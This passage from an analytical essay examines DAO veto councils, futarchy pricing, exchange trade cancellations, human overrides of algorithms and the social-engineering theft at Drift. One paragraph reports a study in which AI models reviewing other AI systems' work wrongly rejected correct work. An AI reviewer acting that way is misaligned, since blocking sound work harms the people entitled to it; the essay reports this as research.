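Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, object that Lohmann's result depends on a government that can precisely set both the banker's preferences and the penalty for overriding the banker. Everyone must also believe that the government would intervene in a crisis and stay out otherwise. Britain's Treasury can instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances", but people will disagree about what counts as extreme, as they did at ENS about what counts as "malicious intent".

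Their alternative is a committee whose members serve overlapping terms, with no override. In their model, some members always vote for zero inflation and others are tempted by surprise inflation, and the public can't tell which are which. A tempted member who has just joined votes for zero inflation after a small shock, to gain a reputation for toughness, but is more likely to vote for surprise inflation after a large one. The committee is therefore strict in normal times and flexible in a crisis, without anyone having to define a crisis.

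Arbitrum's council also has overlapping terms, and new members who want a second term have a similar reason to save the veto for serious cases. But the model depends on the public seeing each member's vote. A multisig records who signed but doesn't show whether the others refused or were unavailable. A council that wants its members to care about their reputations should therefore publish each member's decision, including decisions not to sign.

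### How a veto changes a market price

In a futarchy, distrust can reduce the amount of research that traders do. Take a trader who would spend $10,000 on research to earn $12,000 from trading on the results. If there is a probability v that a veto voids the trades, the research pays only if

(1 − v) × $12,000 ≥ $10,000.

The trader stops doing the research once the veto rate v exceeds one in six, assuming the proposal would otherwise be certain to pass. If it has only a 90% chance of passing, the trader's expected earnings fall to $10,800 before accounting for vetoes, and a veto rate of 7.4% is enough to make the research unprofitable.

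The risk of a veto also varies widely between traders, which the average veto rate doesn't show. If a council cancels only malicious proposals, traders who study honest ones lose nothing. But a trader who specialises in spotting malicious proposals makes money by selling overpriced "pass" tokens, and keeps the profit only if the proposal takes effect. If the council cancels four in five of these proposals, the trader's expected earnings fall from $12,000 to $2,400. Traders therefore earn less from looking for malicious proposals as the council gets better at catching them.

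The DAO could make up for this by paying for evidence that leads to a cancellation. In this example, a reward of $9,500 would be just enough to keep the trader working. That is cheap compared with losing a treasury, although the DAO would have to avoid rewarding people who submit bad proposals so they can report them.

The "pass" price also includes the vetoes that traders expect, and this can hide a council's mistakes. Suppose a proposal is equally likely to add 10% to the token's value or remove 10%, and traders can't tell which. On average it is worth nothing. Now suppose the council can tell, and vetoes 80% of the bad cases. Out of ten such proposals, five good ones and one bad one take effect. A trader who buys in the "pass" market therefore expects a gain of

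(5 × 10% − 1 × 10%) / 6 ≈ 6.7%.

The whole gain comes from the council's judgement. The next table varies how often the council is right and assumes that every proposal it doesn't veto takes effect.

| Bad proposals vetoed | Good proposals vetoed | Price effect if the proposal takes effect | Average gain per proposal submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 0% | +6.7% | +4.0% |
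| 80% | 20% | +6.0% | +3.0% |
| 80% | 60% | +3.3% | +1.0% |
| 20% | 0% | +1.1% | +1.0% |

When the council starts to block one in five good proposals, the price effect falls only from 6.7% to 6.0%, but the DAO loses a quarter of its gain. Traders hardly care about the blocked proposals, because they get their money back. A high "pass" price is therefore poor evidence that a council isn't blocking good proposals.

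A worse problem arises if the council looks at the price. Members who see a gain of 6.7% might conclude that traders think the proposal is sound, and check it less carefully. But traders set that price because they expected a careful check. If the council relaxes and catches only 20% of bad proposals, the true gain is 1.1%, below a 2% passing margin. The council should reach its own view from the text, the code and the source of the money before anyone cites the price as a reason to let a proposal through.

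*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* recommends that a gatekeeper review proposals before trading opens. This avoids some of the trouble because a refusal at that stage voids nobody's trades. Traders would still price in the gatekeeper's judgement, but they would know the decision before spending money on research.

### Two exchanges that cancelled a result

Decision markets have few recorded vetoes, so the best evidence on how traders react to an override comes from ordinary exchanges. The largest case is the London Metal Exchange's (LME) cancellation of about $12 billion in nickel trades on March 8, 2022. The price of nickel had risen 69% the day before and rose by more than 100% early that morning, according to Freshfields' *The English Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of LME nickel crisis claims*. The LME suspended nickel trading at 8:15. It cancelled every nickel trade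 made that day before the suspension at 12:05, according to the High Court's *R Elliott Associates LP Ors. v. The London Metal Exchange Anor* (2023).

The hedge fund Elliott Associates and the trading firm Jane Street sued the LME. Elliott said the cancellation had cost it about $456 million in profits. The LME replied that it had the power and a duty to cancel the trades because of a record $20 billion in margin calls, which are demands for more collateral from traders whose positions are losing money (Insurance Journal's *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* (2023)). The High Court ruled for the LME in November 2023. Elliott lost its appeal in October 2024, and Judge Stephen Males called the price movement "a once in a generation event" (Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*).

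In March 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the LME about £9.2 million, the regulator's first fine against a British exchange. The fine was for weak controls in the hours before the suspension, not for cancelling the trades.

Nickel trading on the LME fell sharply after the cancellation and later recovered. Lost trust probably caused some of the fall, but the LME also introduced daily price limits and didn't reopen nickel trading during Asian hours until March 2023. With shorter hours, fewer people would have traded even if they had trusted the market completely.

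Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange that runs on its own blockchain, had a similar crisis in March 2025. A trader bet heavily against a small token called JELLY, and then its price rose sharply. The exchange's vault, which uses customers' deposits to take over failing positions, took on the bet and soon had a paper loss of more than $10 million. The network's validators voted to delist JELLY and settled the positions at $0.0095, far below the market price. This turned the vault's loss into a profit of about $700,000.

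Hyperliquid's token fell by about a fifth, and the chief executive of Bitget, a rival exchange, compared Hyperliquid to FTX, which collapsed in 2022. Hyperliquid's foundation promised to compensate traders who lost out, except those whose accounts it had flagged as suspicious. By May, monthly trading on the exchange had reached a record.

Customers returned to both exchanges, which suggests that one override doesn't have to destroy a market, but this offers little reassurance about overrides in governance.

 

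People who produce or use nickel need a market where they can hedge against price changes, and the London Metal Exchange sets the benchmark price. A trader in a small DAO's decision market has no such need and can trade something else.

The losses also differ, because Elliott lost profits on trades it thought were complete, while futarchy traders know from the start that one of the two markets will be void. A veto returns their money under the same rule if it counts as the proposal failing. That should damage trust less, provided the DAO publishes the rule before trading opens. Hyperliquid's settlement is the example to avoid, because the validators chose the price afterwards and their choice rescued the exchange's own vault.

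### Venus and ZINC

The veto at Venus probably damaged credibility less than cancelling a majority vote usually would, because the proposer had promised tokens to supporters. The cancelled takeover had most of the votes, but those votes partly reflected the appeal of the payment. The veto was also consistent with the rules, since the power to cancel existed before anyone voted. It denied supporters the promised payment but protected a treasury that everyone else might have lost. If the veto reduced trust in Venus, it was probably because some holders began to wonder what else the veto holder might cancel.

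A dispute at MetaDAO in June 2026 was much messier. A project had raised about $969,000 through the platform to build a privacy tool, and its investors held a token called ZKFG. The team dropped the idea, refunded about $500,000 and built a mining game called Zinc, with a separate token, ZINC. The game was soon earning revenue at an annual rate of about $57.8 million. According to Live Bitcoin News' *ZKFG Buyout Battle Escalates as Zinc Moves to Block New MetaDAO Proposal* (2026), no legal document tied Zinc's intellectual property to the original project.

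Proposal ZKFG-006, submitted on June 9, offered to buy out ZKFG holders at up to $0.15 a token. It passed its market, but nobody carried it out. MEXC's *Leading Solana revenue generator Zinc faces governance battle with investor DAO* (2026) reports the reasons given by the people who wrote the next proposal, including MetaDAO co-founder Proph3t. They said that ZKFG-006 did not provide for transferring intellectual property, contained no executable instructions, and broke MetaDAO's policy on buying back tokens for more than the value of the assets behind them.

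These reasons are different in kind. If a proposal has no valid instructions, the software has nothing to run, and nobody needs a veto to stop it. The policy on buybacks is a judgement about what holders should be allowed to approve, and enforcing it after the market has decided is effectively a veto. Someone could have checked both points before trading opened. A commentator known as The White Whale also alleged that MetaDAO's founders had asked for a deposit towards the buyout, then declared the proposal invalid after they had received the money and the proposal had passed. If that is accurate, it would have hurt trust more than the defects did.

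The next proposal, ZKFG-007, would have required the buyers to put money in escrow. If they didn't, it would have banned new proposals affecting Zinc for 90 days. SolanaFloor's *New $ZINC Proposal Promises Buyout and Airdrop to Early Supporters* reports that Zinc opposed the proposal, the two sides began private talks, and the market rejected it.

A third attempt, ZKFG-008, passed on June 20. Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's Futarchy Just Executed Its First Onchain Take-Private as ZKFG-008 Passes* (2026) gives the final prices as $0.1614 in the "pass" market and $0.1545 in the "fail" market, after $647,450 of trading. Holders could redeem their tokens at $0.15 if the buyers funded the escrow within seven days. Otherwise everyone would get their deposits back and the intellectual property would stay where it was. Early supporters would also share 5,000 ZINC, worth about $90,000.

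Solana Compass treats the gap between the two prices as the market's estimate of what the deal was worth. That reading is odd, because buyers were paying $0.1614 for a token they could soon redeem for $0.15. The free ZINC can't explain this, because it went to people who had held ZKFG on May 25, not to new buyers. Traders may have doubted that the escrow would be funded, or hoped for a share of any leftover money. Or the buyers may have been people who wanted the deal to pass. The group behind the proposal had a motive to buy and, with about 65% of the circulating tokens, probably the means. The prices alone can't show which explanation is right.

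People disagreed just as sharply about whether the deal was fair. Malisha Stanojevic, a ZKFG holder who founded Streamflow, argued that each token was worth at least $2.15, or 14 times the offer. Others replied that he was complaining about a failed trade. SolanaFloor also found that some people praised MetaDAO's founders for brokering a solution, while others thought futarchy's founders should not broker deals at all.

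The second group has a point. The market approved one deal that didn't happen and then another that the parties had negotiated in private. MetaDAO could have avoided most of the damage by rejecting ZKFG-006 as incomplete on the first day and listing what was missing. Traders would have lost nothing, and nobody would have had to explain why a winning proposal didn't count.

### Trying to measure the loss of trust

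To estimate the standing cost in their formula, Elem and Talmon first tried to measure how communities feel about emergency powers. They collected 271 posts from forums and Twitter and scored them with VADER, a program that rates text from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), mainly by looking up words in a list. They report an average of +0.028 and take it as a sign that communities tend to accept interventions.

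That figure is the average of ten group averages, not of all 271 posts, so three posts about Gnosis count as much as 50 posts about recovering stolen money. Weighting every post equally gives +0.007. The result also depends heavily on where the posts came from.

| Posts | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| About seven particular cases | 123 | +0.076 |
| General Twitter discussions | 148 | −0.050 |
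| All posts, weighted equally | 271 | +0.007 |

Elem and Talmon label a score of +0.095 "neutral", so either version of the overall average is neutral too. It is also doubtful that the scores measure acceptance. A post that says "the attacker stole everything and the team was right to freeze the funds" contains several negative words, even though its writer supports the freeze. Another post may be cheerful because the money came back, whatever its writer thinks of the people who hold the keys.

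Elem and Talmon then put the sentiment score, s, into a formula for the standing cost:

CentralizationCost = MarketCap × DiscountRate × (1 − s).

MarketCap is the total value of the DAO's tokens, and DiscountRate is the percentage investors subtract from that value because the power exists. For a DAO worth $100 million with a discount rate of 1%, a score of +0.028 gives a cost of $972,000. The most hostile of the ten groups (−0.267) would give $1,267,000, and the friendliest (+0.236) would give $764,000. At a discount rate of 3%, all three figures would triple. Nobody has measured the discount rate, which affects the cost far more than sentiment does.

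Contrary to the study's claim, the sentiment scores can't validate the prediction that public approval lowers the standing cost, because the formula assumes that relationship and the study contains no token prices to test it against. The formula also rules out a safeguard making a DAO more valuable, because s can't exceed 1 and so the cost can't fall below zero as long as the discount rate is positive.

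The obvious way to measure the discount directly is to see how a token's price changes when its DAO adopts or abolishes a veto. Suppose the true effect is a fall of 1%, and the token's price typically moves 5% a day for unrelated reasons. A researcher who looked at one day's price change for each DAO would need about 200 such events for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Among the 48 DAOs in the census by Pahari and colleagues, only 11 with on-chain voting had a designated veto authority.

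The veto's effect on price is also harder to isolate because DAOs tend to adopt vetoes just after an attack or a warning, when the price is already reacting to bad news. Investors also don't know about some of these powers, and the price includes no discount for a power until they find out. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains, which found that 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could gain the ability with fairly small changes.

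Measuring participation may be more practical. A futarchy could record how many people trade each proposal and how much they stake, and a voting DAO could record turnout and the number of proposals from outsiders. If these measures fell after a veto and stayed low while similar DAOs held steady, that would be better evidence of lost trust than forum posts.

### When a safeguard raises trust

Pahari and colleagues accept that a veto makes a DAO more secure, but say it helps to "cripple the promise of decentralized governance". The opposing view is that people are more willing to rely on a mechanism if they know someone can block a theft, because a promise to carry out every result is worth little to a token holder if one result may be the loss of the treasury.

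Suppose a DAO's treasury accounts for 40% of its token's value, and there is a 5% chance each year of an attack that takes all of it. Holders expect to lose 2% of the token's value a year. A council that stops four out of five attacks saves them 1.6% a year. If wrongful vetoes and general unease cost them less than that, the council makes the token more valuable. For a DAO with a small treasury, or one where buying a majority of votes is very expensive, the saving might be 0.1%, and even mild distrust of the council would outweigh it.

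Elem and Talmon suggest that the gain could be larger on blockchains that serve regulated businesses, where customers may prefer a network whose operators can intervene. They call this a "regulatory premium" but cite no prices as evidence. Such a premium is plausible for a bank that answers to a regulator, but less so for someone who chose a blockchain because nobody could interfere with it.

The best evidence for the opposing view is how token holders have voted. Compound's voters created a guardian and later extended its role. ENS is more informative because its voters had already seen the disadvantages. They refused to renew their first council after the argument over a threatened veto, but then chose a new one with narrower grounds for using its veto. They seem to have objected to how much discretion the council had rather than to having a council. These votes leave out anyone who had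 already sold their tokens or stopped voting, so they may overstate how popular vetoes are.

StakeWise's holders faced the same choice with a much wider power. After its multisig destroyed and reissued the stolen tokens, posts about the rescue scored +0.210, among the most positive in Elem and Talmon's sample. The team then started a vote to give up the power. People can be grateful for a rescue and still not want anyone to keep the ability to rewrite their balances, which is a good reason not to treat approval of one intervention as consent to a permanent power.

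## Checking that the people can judge what they are asked to stop

Yuan Finance, a crypto project, had a veto holder in September 2021, but a malicious proposal still got through. Feichtinger and colleagues write that an attacker bought 4% of the governance tokens and used them to pass a proposal that gave the attacker's contract control of the DAO. The attacker then created a practically unlimited number of tokens and used them to drain about $282,000 from exchange pools.

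The developers who had deployed the original contracts could veto any proposal. They blocked later attempts to empty the treasury, so the veto worked and they were willing to use it. Neither Feichtinger and colleagues nor Pahari and colleagues explain why the developers let the first proposal through. Pahari and colleagues conclude that veto holders must follow every open vote and recognise malicious proposals before execution.

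Malicious proposals are easy to overlook. At Build Finance, members spotted the first takeover attempt in the DAO's chat and voted it down. The next day the attacker moved the tokens to another wallet and submitted a second proposal, which passed unnoticed. At Kleros, an attacker submitted a proposal through a custom-built contract, probably to avoid automatic alerts, but members found it in time.

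At Indexed Finance, the first attacker sold their tokens before voting ended. That left them below the proposal threshold, so anyone could have cancelled the proposal, but nobody did.

### Missed and mistaken vetoes

A veto holder can fail to stop a bad decision, as happened at Yuan, or block a good one by mistake.

Yam Finance's team faced both risks in July 2022. The Block's *Yam Finance thwarts governance attack aimed at hijacking its treasury* (2022) reports that the attack began on July 7 and that the DAO detected it two days later, in time for the team to cancel the attacker's proposal. But a few days earlier, token holders had voted off-chain to let people redeem their tokens for a share of the treasury. Each token traded at $0.11 and would have been redeemed for $0.25. The team called for another vote instead, and holders waited several months for an on-chain proposal that let them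 redeem. If redemption was a sound decision, the delay was in effect a mistaken veto. The team may have sincerely believed that paying out the treasury would harm the project.

Mistaken vetoes can outnumber correct ones even when the reviewer is good. Suppose that a mechanism makes 1,000 decisions and 20 of them are bad. A reviewer catches 80% of the bad decisions and wrongly stops 5% of the good ones:

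correct vetoes = 0.80 × 20 = 16

mistaken vetoes = 0.05 × 980 = 49.

Three out of four vetoes are therefore mistaken, because good decisions far outnumber bad ones. Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a veto holder, since this reviewer is right about 94.7% of all decisions, while someone who approved everything would be right about 98%.

The reviewer is still worth having if a bad decision does more than about three times as much harm as a mistaken veto, since the reviewer stops 49 good decisions along with 16 bad ones. The theft of a treasury easily meets that threshold, but a slightly overpriced grant may not. The threshold rises as bad decisions become rarer. If only two of the 1,000 were bad, the same reviewer would make about 31 mistaken vetoes for every correct one.

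A reviewer can also choose how much suspicion to require before using the veto. The next table varies only this threshold and holds constant the reviewer's ability to tell good decisions from bad. It uses the standard signal detection model, in which good and bad decisions produce overlapping bell curves of suspicion. Each missed veto costs $1 million.

| How readily the reviewer vetoes | Bad decisions stopped (of 20) | Good decisions stopped (of 980) | Total cost if a mistaken veto costs $20,000 | Total cost if a mistaken veto costs $100,000 |
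|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctantly | 11 | 10 | $8.9 million | $9.7 million |
| As in the example | 16 | 49 | $5.0 million | $8.9 million |
| Readily | 18 | 112 | $4.2 million | $13.2 million |
| Very readily | 19 | 196 | $4.9 million | $20.6 million |

Having no reviewer would cost $20 million, so the most suspicious reviewer, who catches 19 of the 20 bad decisions, is still worse than none if mistaken vetoes are expensive. A DAO that praises its council only for the attacks it stops will push council members to act like the reviewers at the bottom of the table.

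*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a shift of this kind in AI models that check other AI systems' work. Across 4,551 judgements on compliance tasks, elaborate records of how the work was done made some models confidently reject correct work, but didn't make the models miss errors. Adding a single label removed only part of this excess suspicion. The study tested AI models, so people may react differently. It is most relevant to councils that use AI to screen proposals, since a long and careful explanation could make an honest proposal look worse.

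### When people overrule an algorithm

The best evidence on how well people choose when to intervene comes from courts and hiring, where researchers can track the outcomes of decisions. These studies are still useful evidence about human judgement, but their algorithms were simple scoring tools from 2020 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how people would compare with current AI.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, decided by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. In each case, the judge received a report that scored the defendant's risk of missing a court date and risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

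A judge who detains more people will see less misconduct whether or not they choose well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the researchers asked how much misconduct there would have been if the city had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

That comparison requires knowing how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Within each shift, cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

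On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The good judges would have been hard to pick out in advance. They had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The two groups seem to have differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm left out. In a survey, the good judges put more weight than the others on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, and less on demographic factors such as race.

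The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became more likely to detain unrelated low-risk defendants. A council that has just dealt with a theft may likewise become too suspicious of the next few proposals.

Hiring managers had similar trouble. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, followed 15 companies that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they wanted. People hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer, a useful gain for companies where half of all workers who left did so within 99 days.

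Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. The 445 managers made an average of 22% of the exceptions they could have made. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants.

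The data didn't include job offers, so some of these exceptions may not have been real choices. A manager might have hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had said no. The researchers therefore looked at higher-rated applicants who were passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens and yellows stayed about 14% and 12% longer than the reds whom managers had hired ahead of them. Managers who made exceptions might have been looking for faster workers instead of loyal ones, but the researchers found no sign of this where they had data on output.

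Both studies suggest that people intervene too often when they disagree with a useful algorithm. The studies are weaker evidence about vetoes in a DAO, where a proposal may be an attack designed to exploit the voting rules. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that their result may not hold for more complex work. They cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals recognised quality that CVs and other measurements had missed. Checking a proposal's code or tracing its votes is probably more like reviewing a scientific proposal than hiring for a simple job.

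### When people agree too easily

Reviewers can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it properly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who saw a risk score anchored on the number. Their decisions became no more accurate, and in some conditions racial disparity increased. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer.

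A recommendation can influence people beyond the information it contains. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* analyses a natural experiment in which bail judges received a recommendation in some cases and not in others. Recommending leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks the recommendation may have changed how risky certain decisions were for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone against advice may expect more blame if that person commits a crime. A council that cancels a popular proposal is similarly exposed to blame, since it can't point to the vote in its defence.

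Public scrutiny doesn't necessarily improve judgment. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the vote, and misconduct barely changed. Elections may therefore make council members more cautious without making them better at recognising attacks.

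### Does human oversight legitimise bad systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and present the reviewer as the safeguard. If the system does harm, the agency and the company that sold it can shift responsibility to the person who approved the result.

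Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, then produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could review both before the system went into use.

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) raise a related worry about military uses of AI research. They argue that institutions can treat a documented ethics review as a substitute for changing a decision. But their remedy is to give people more power, through a formal veto with narrow grounds, collective decisions, a right of appeal and protection from retaliation. They have no data on whether this would work, and their mathematical model assumes that a binding veto makes responsibility fully enforceable.

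The usual reply to Green is that people have information the system lacks. In one of the bail reports, a pretrial officer noted evidence of mental illness and a threat to a victim or witness, neither of which affected the score. The best judges made good use of such details. A voting contract also counts votes without checking where they came from, but OpenZeppelin could trace the source of many votes at Compound.

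But extra information isn't enough, since most of the judges had it and still did worse than the algorithm. Green's argument is strongest when a reviewer must approve hundreds of cases a day and sees only what the system has already used. It is weaker for a DAO that votes on a few proposals a month and can give its council evidence that the vote leaves out. Such a DAO should still test whether its council can use that evidence before relying on the council. It should also fix easily corrected weaknesses in its rules, such as a missing timelock, instead of expecting the council to make up for them.

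### Approval in name only

A reviewer can formally approve a decision while hardly looking at the case. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at the American health insurer Cigna that flagged claims when a patient's diagnosis didn't match the company's list for that test or procedure. Company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

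Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine tests and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care.

The last point is fair, although patients could still be left with the bill. A doctor might also reasonably reject claims with the same coding error as a group. But 1.2 seconds is too short to read a patient's file, so these doctors could not have used any medical knowledge that the system lacked.

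Speed is easier to interpret than the number of overrides. In the earlier example, a perfect reviewer would veto only 2% of decisions, and a reviewer who never looked would veto none. Over 50 decisions, the two might have identical records. A high override rate doesn't prove careful review either. The bail judges overrode 18% of recommendations, but they usually decided from the written report before the hearing, and the hearing generally lasted less than five minutes.

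### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act tries to prevent this kind of empty approval in "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

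The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

The AI Act requires both reviewers to agree before anyone can proceed, whereas a 2-of-2 multisig veto requires both signers to agree before it can block a decision. The difference is large if the two reviewers are independent and each has the abilities in the earlier example.

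| Rule | Bad decisions stopped (of 20) | Good decisions stopped (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 16 | 49 |
| Both must agree to stop | 13 | 2 |
| Both must agree to proceed | 19 | 96 |

The AI Act's rule leads to more mistaken refusals but fewer missed errors, which makes sense when a false match could lead to action against the wrong person. Requiring both reviewers to agree before stopping something suits decisions where blocking good work would do serious harm and a missed error would do limited harm. The figures for both rules depend on the reviewers working separately. If the second reviewer repeats the first's conclusion, the result is the same as with one reviewer.

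The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for most of its high-risk requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. For uses such as hiring and biometric identification, the new start date would be December 2027 at the latest. Organisations should check the timetable now in force for their type of system.

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

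An organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding someone who approves everything. European data protection authorities have said the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

Most DAO proposals fall outside both laws, because a token vote isn't an AI system and a treasury transfer usually doesn't use personal data to make a decision about someone. The laws are still a useful model for what a DAO should expect from its veto holders, but neither specifies how many errors a reviewer must catch.

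### Working conditions for a real review

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as an organisational problem before a software one. Reviewers need to know that they may override a decision, and their training should include cases in which the system is known to be wrong. They also need relevant information when they decide, and their careers shouldn't suffer if an override slows down the work.

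Reviewing 1,000 decisions for thirty minutes each takes 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work for one person. If five signers each review everything, the total is 2,500 hours. A DAO that can't support this much review should reduce the number of cases, for example by exempting small payments up to a fixed monthly total, rather than the time spent on each. Each review also has to finish before the timelock expires.

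The DAO should also name one person to examine each proposal and report to the others. Anyone could have cancelled the attack at Indexed Finance, so each member could assume that somebody else was watching.

Veto holders need an analysis of the code and the votes that is independent of the proposer, and a reliable way to see what they are signing. Each reviewer should write down a provisional judgement before seeing the others' views, so that they are less likely to all repeat the same mistake.

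An employee who can reject a proposal but expects to be fired for it has little real authority. The same is true of a council member whose main client is the proposer. A DAO can reduce this pressure by paying members the same amount whatever they decide and letting them pass a case to someone with no stake in it.

A DAO can test its council with realistic proposals on a test network, some sound and some malicious, without saying which are which. Some should arrive by unusual routes, as the Kleros attack did, to check that the alerts work. Without these tests, the council may get almost no practice, because bad decisions may be very rare. In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), researchers told participants that organisations only use AI systems that are very good at the task, which makes the remaining errors hard to spot.

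A small test can reveal a serious weakness. Suppose a council passes the test if it catches at least six of ten malicious proposals. A council that normally catches 80% of such proposals would fail about 3% of the time, while one that catches 20% would pass less than 1% of the time. Measuring mistaken vetoes takes many more cases. A council that approves all 20 sound proposals in a test could still have a true error rate of up to about 14%, or 137 mistaken vetoes in the earlier example.

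A DAO should record how long each council member spends on a case, for approvals as well as vetoes, alongside the member's published decision and reasons. Vetoes are hard to evaluate because a blocked proposal has no results to examine, just as a detained defendant has no chance to miss a court date. The DAO can partly address this by asking outside experts to judge a random sample of past cases without telling them what the council decided. It can also follow blocked proposals that later pass in a similar form, as the plan to redeem tokens did at Yam. If those proposals turn out well, the council has probably been vetoing too readily.

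## Protecting the veto from theft and deception

A council that judges proposals well can still have its keys stolen or be tricked into signing something its members did not intend. A multisig checks only that it has received enough valid signatures. Anyone who can supply them, by stealing keys or deceiving signers, gets every power the multisig has, including powers its honest members have never used.

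A thief will aim for the widest power the keys give. If the same signers can cancel proposals and replace the code, the thief will want their keys in order to replace the code. A DAO that thinks of these signers as its veto holders may protect their keys too weakly, because it overlooks this second power.

### Holding money and governing

Some multisigs own assets directly, as Gitcoin's does. A thief can take no more than the balance, and the owner can limit the loss by splitting the money among several accounts, capping each payment, or allowing payments only to listed addresses. In the largest crypto theft so far, in October 2026, thieves attacked the signing system of the exchange Binance and took $6.3 billion in directly held assets in about 20 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026).

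Other multisigs govern contracts that hold other people's money. They may own nothing themselves, but they can change the contracts' rules. Drift's security council was one. Garcia (2026), in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*, puts the exchange's deposits at more than $400 million. A designer should have counted all of that money when deciding how well to protect five people's keys.

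Thieves need signatures whether a multisig holds funds or governs, so the same advice about storing keys and reading transactions applies. Caps and address lists are less useful for a multisig that governs, because it can often change them. Delays are more useful there, because a change of administrator can nearly always wait a day, while an exchange has to pay its customers promptly.

### The theft at Drift

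In late 2025, people posing as a trading firm began befriending Drift's staff. According to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), they attended industry conferences and working sessions, helped fix minor problems and deposited over $1 million of their own money. Gizmodo's *Crypto project details alleged 6 month North Korean intel op* (2026) reports that one contributor may have opened malicious code and that another installed an app the group presented as its own product. By then the group were familiar business partners, and their requests looked routine.

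Any two of the council's five members could approve an administrative change. Solana transactions normally expire about 90 seconds after signing, but a feature called a durable nonce keeps a signed transaction valid until someone uses it. Exchanges and custodians rely on this feature when they sign on offline computers. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (2026) traces the first preparations on the blockchain to March 11. The thieves created several durable nonce accounts between March 23 and 30, and persuaded council members to approve transactions that seemed ordinary but secretly authorized major administrative changes.

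On March 27, Drift moved its council to a new 2-of-5 arrangement with no timelock, so two approvals could take effect as soon as anyone submitted them.

On April 1, the thieves used administrator powers to make the exchange accept a nearly worthless token as collateral and to raise the withdrawal limits. They then took out real assets in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes, or roughly $24 million a minute. Key holders, the fastest type of group in Elem and Talmon's sample, typically needed about 30 minutes to contain an attack, so a normal response would have come too late.

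Drift first estimated the loss at about $280 million, TRM Labs says $285 million, and Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) says nearly $300 million. Drift's later list of stolen tokens totals $295.7 million. Drift first linked the attack to UNC4736, the North Korean group blamed for robbing the lending service Radiant, but Drift (2026) now says the security company Mandiant has traced it to another North Korean group, UNC6862.

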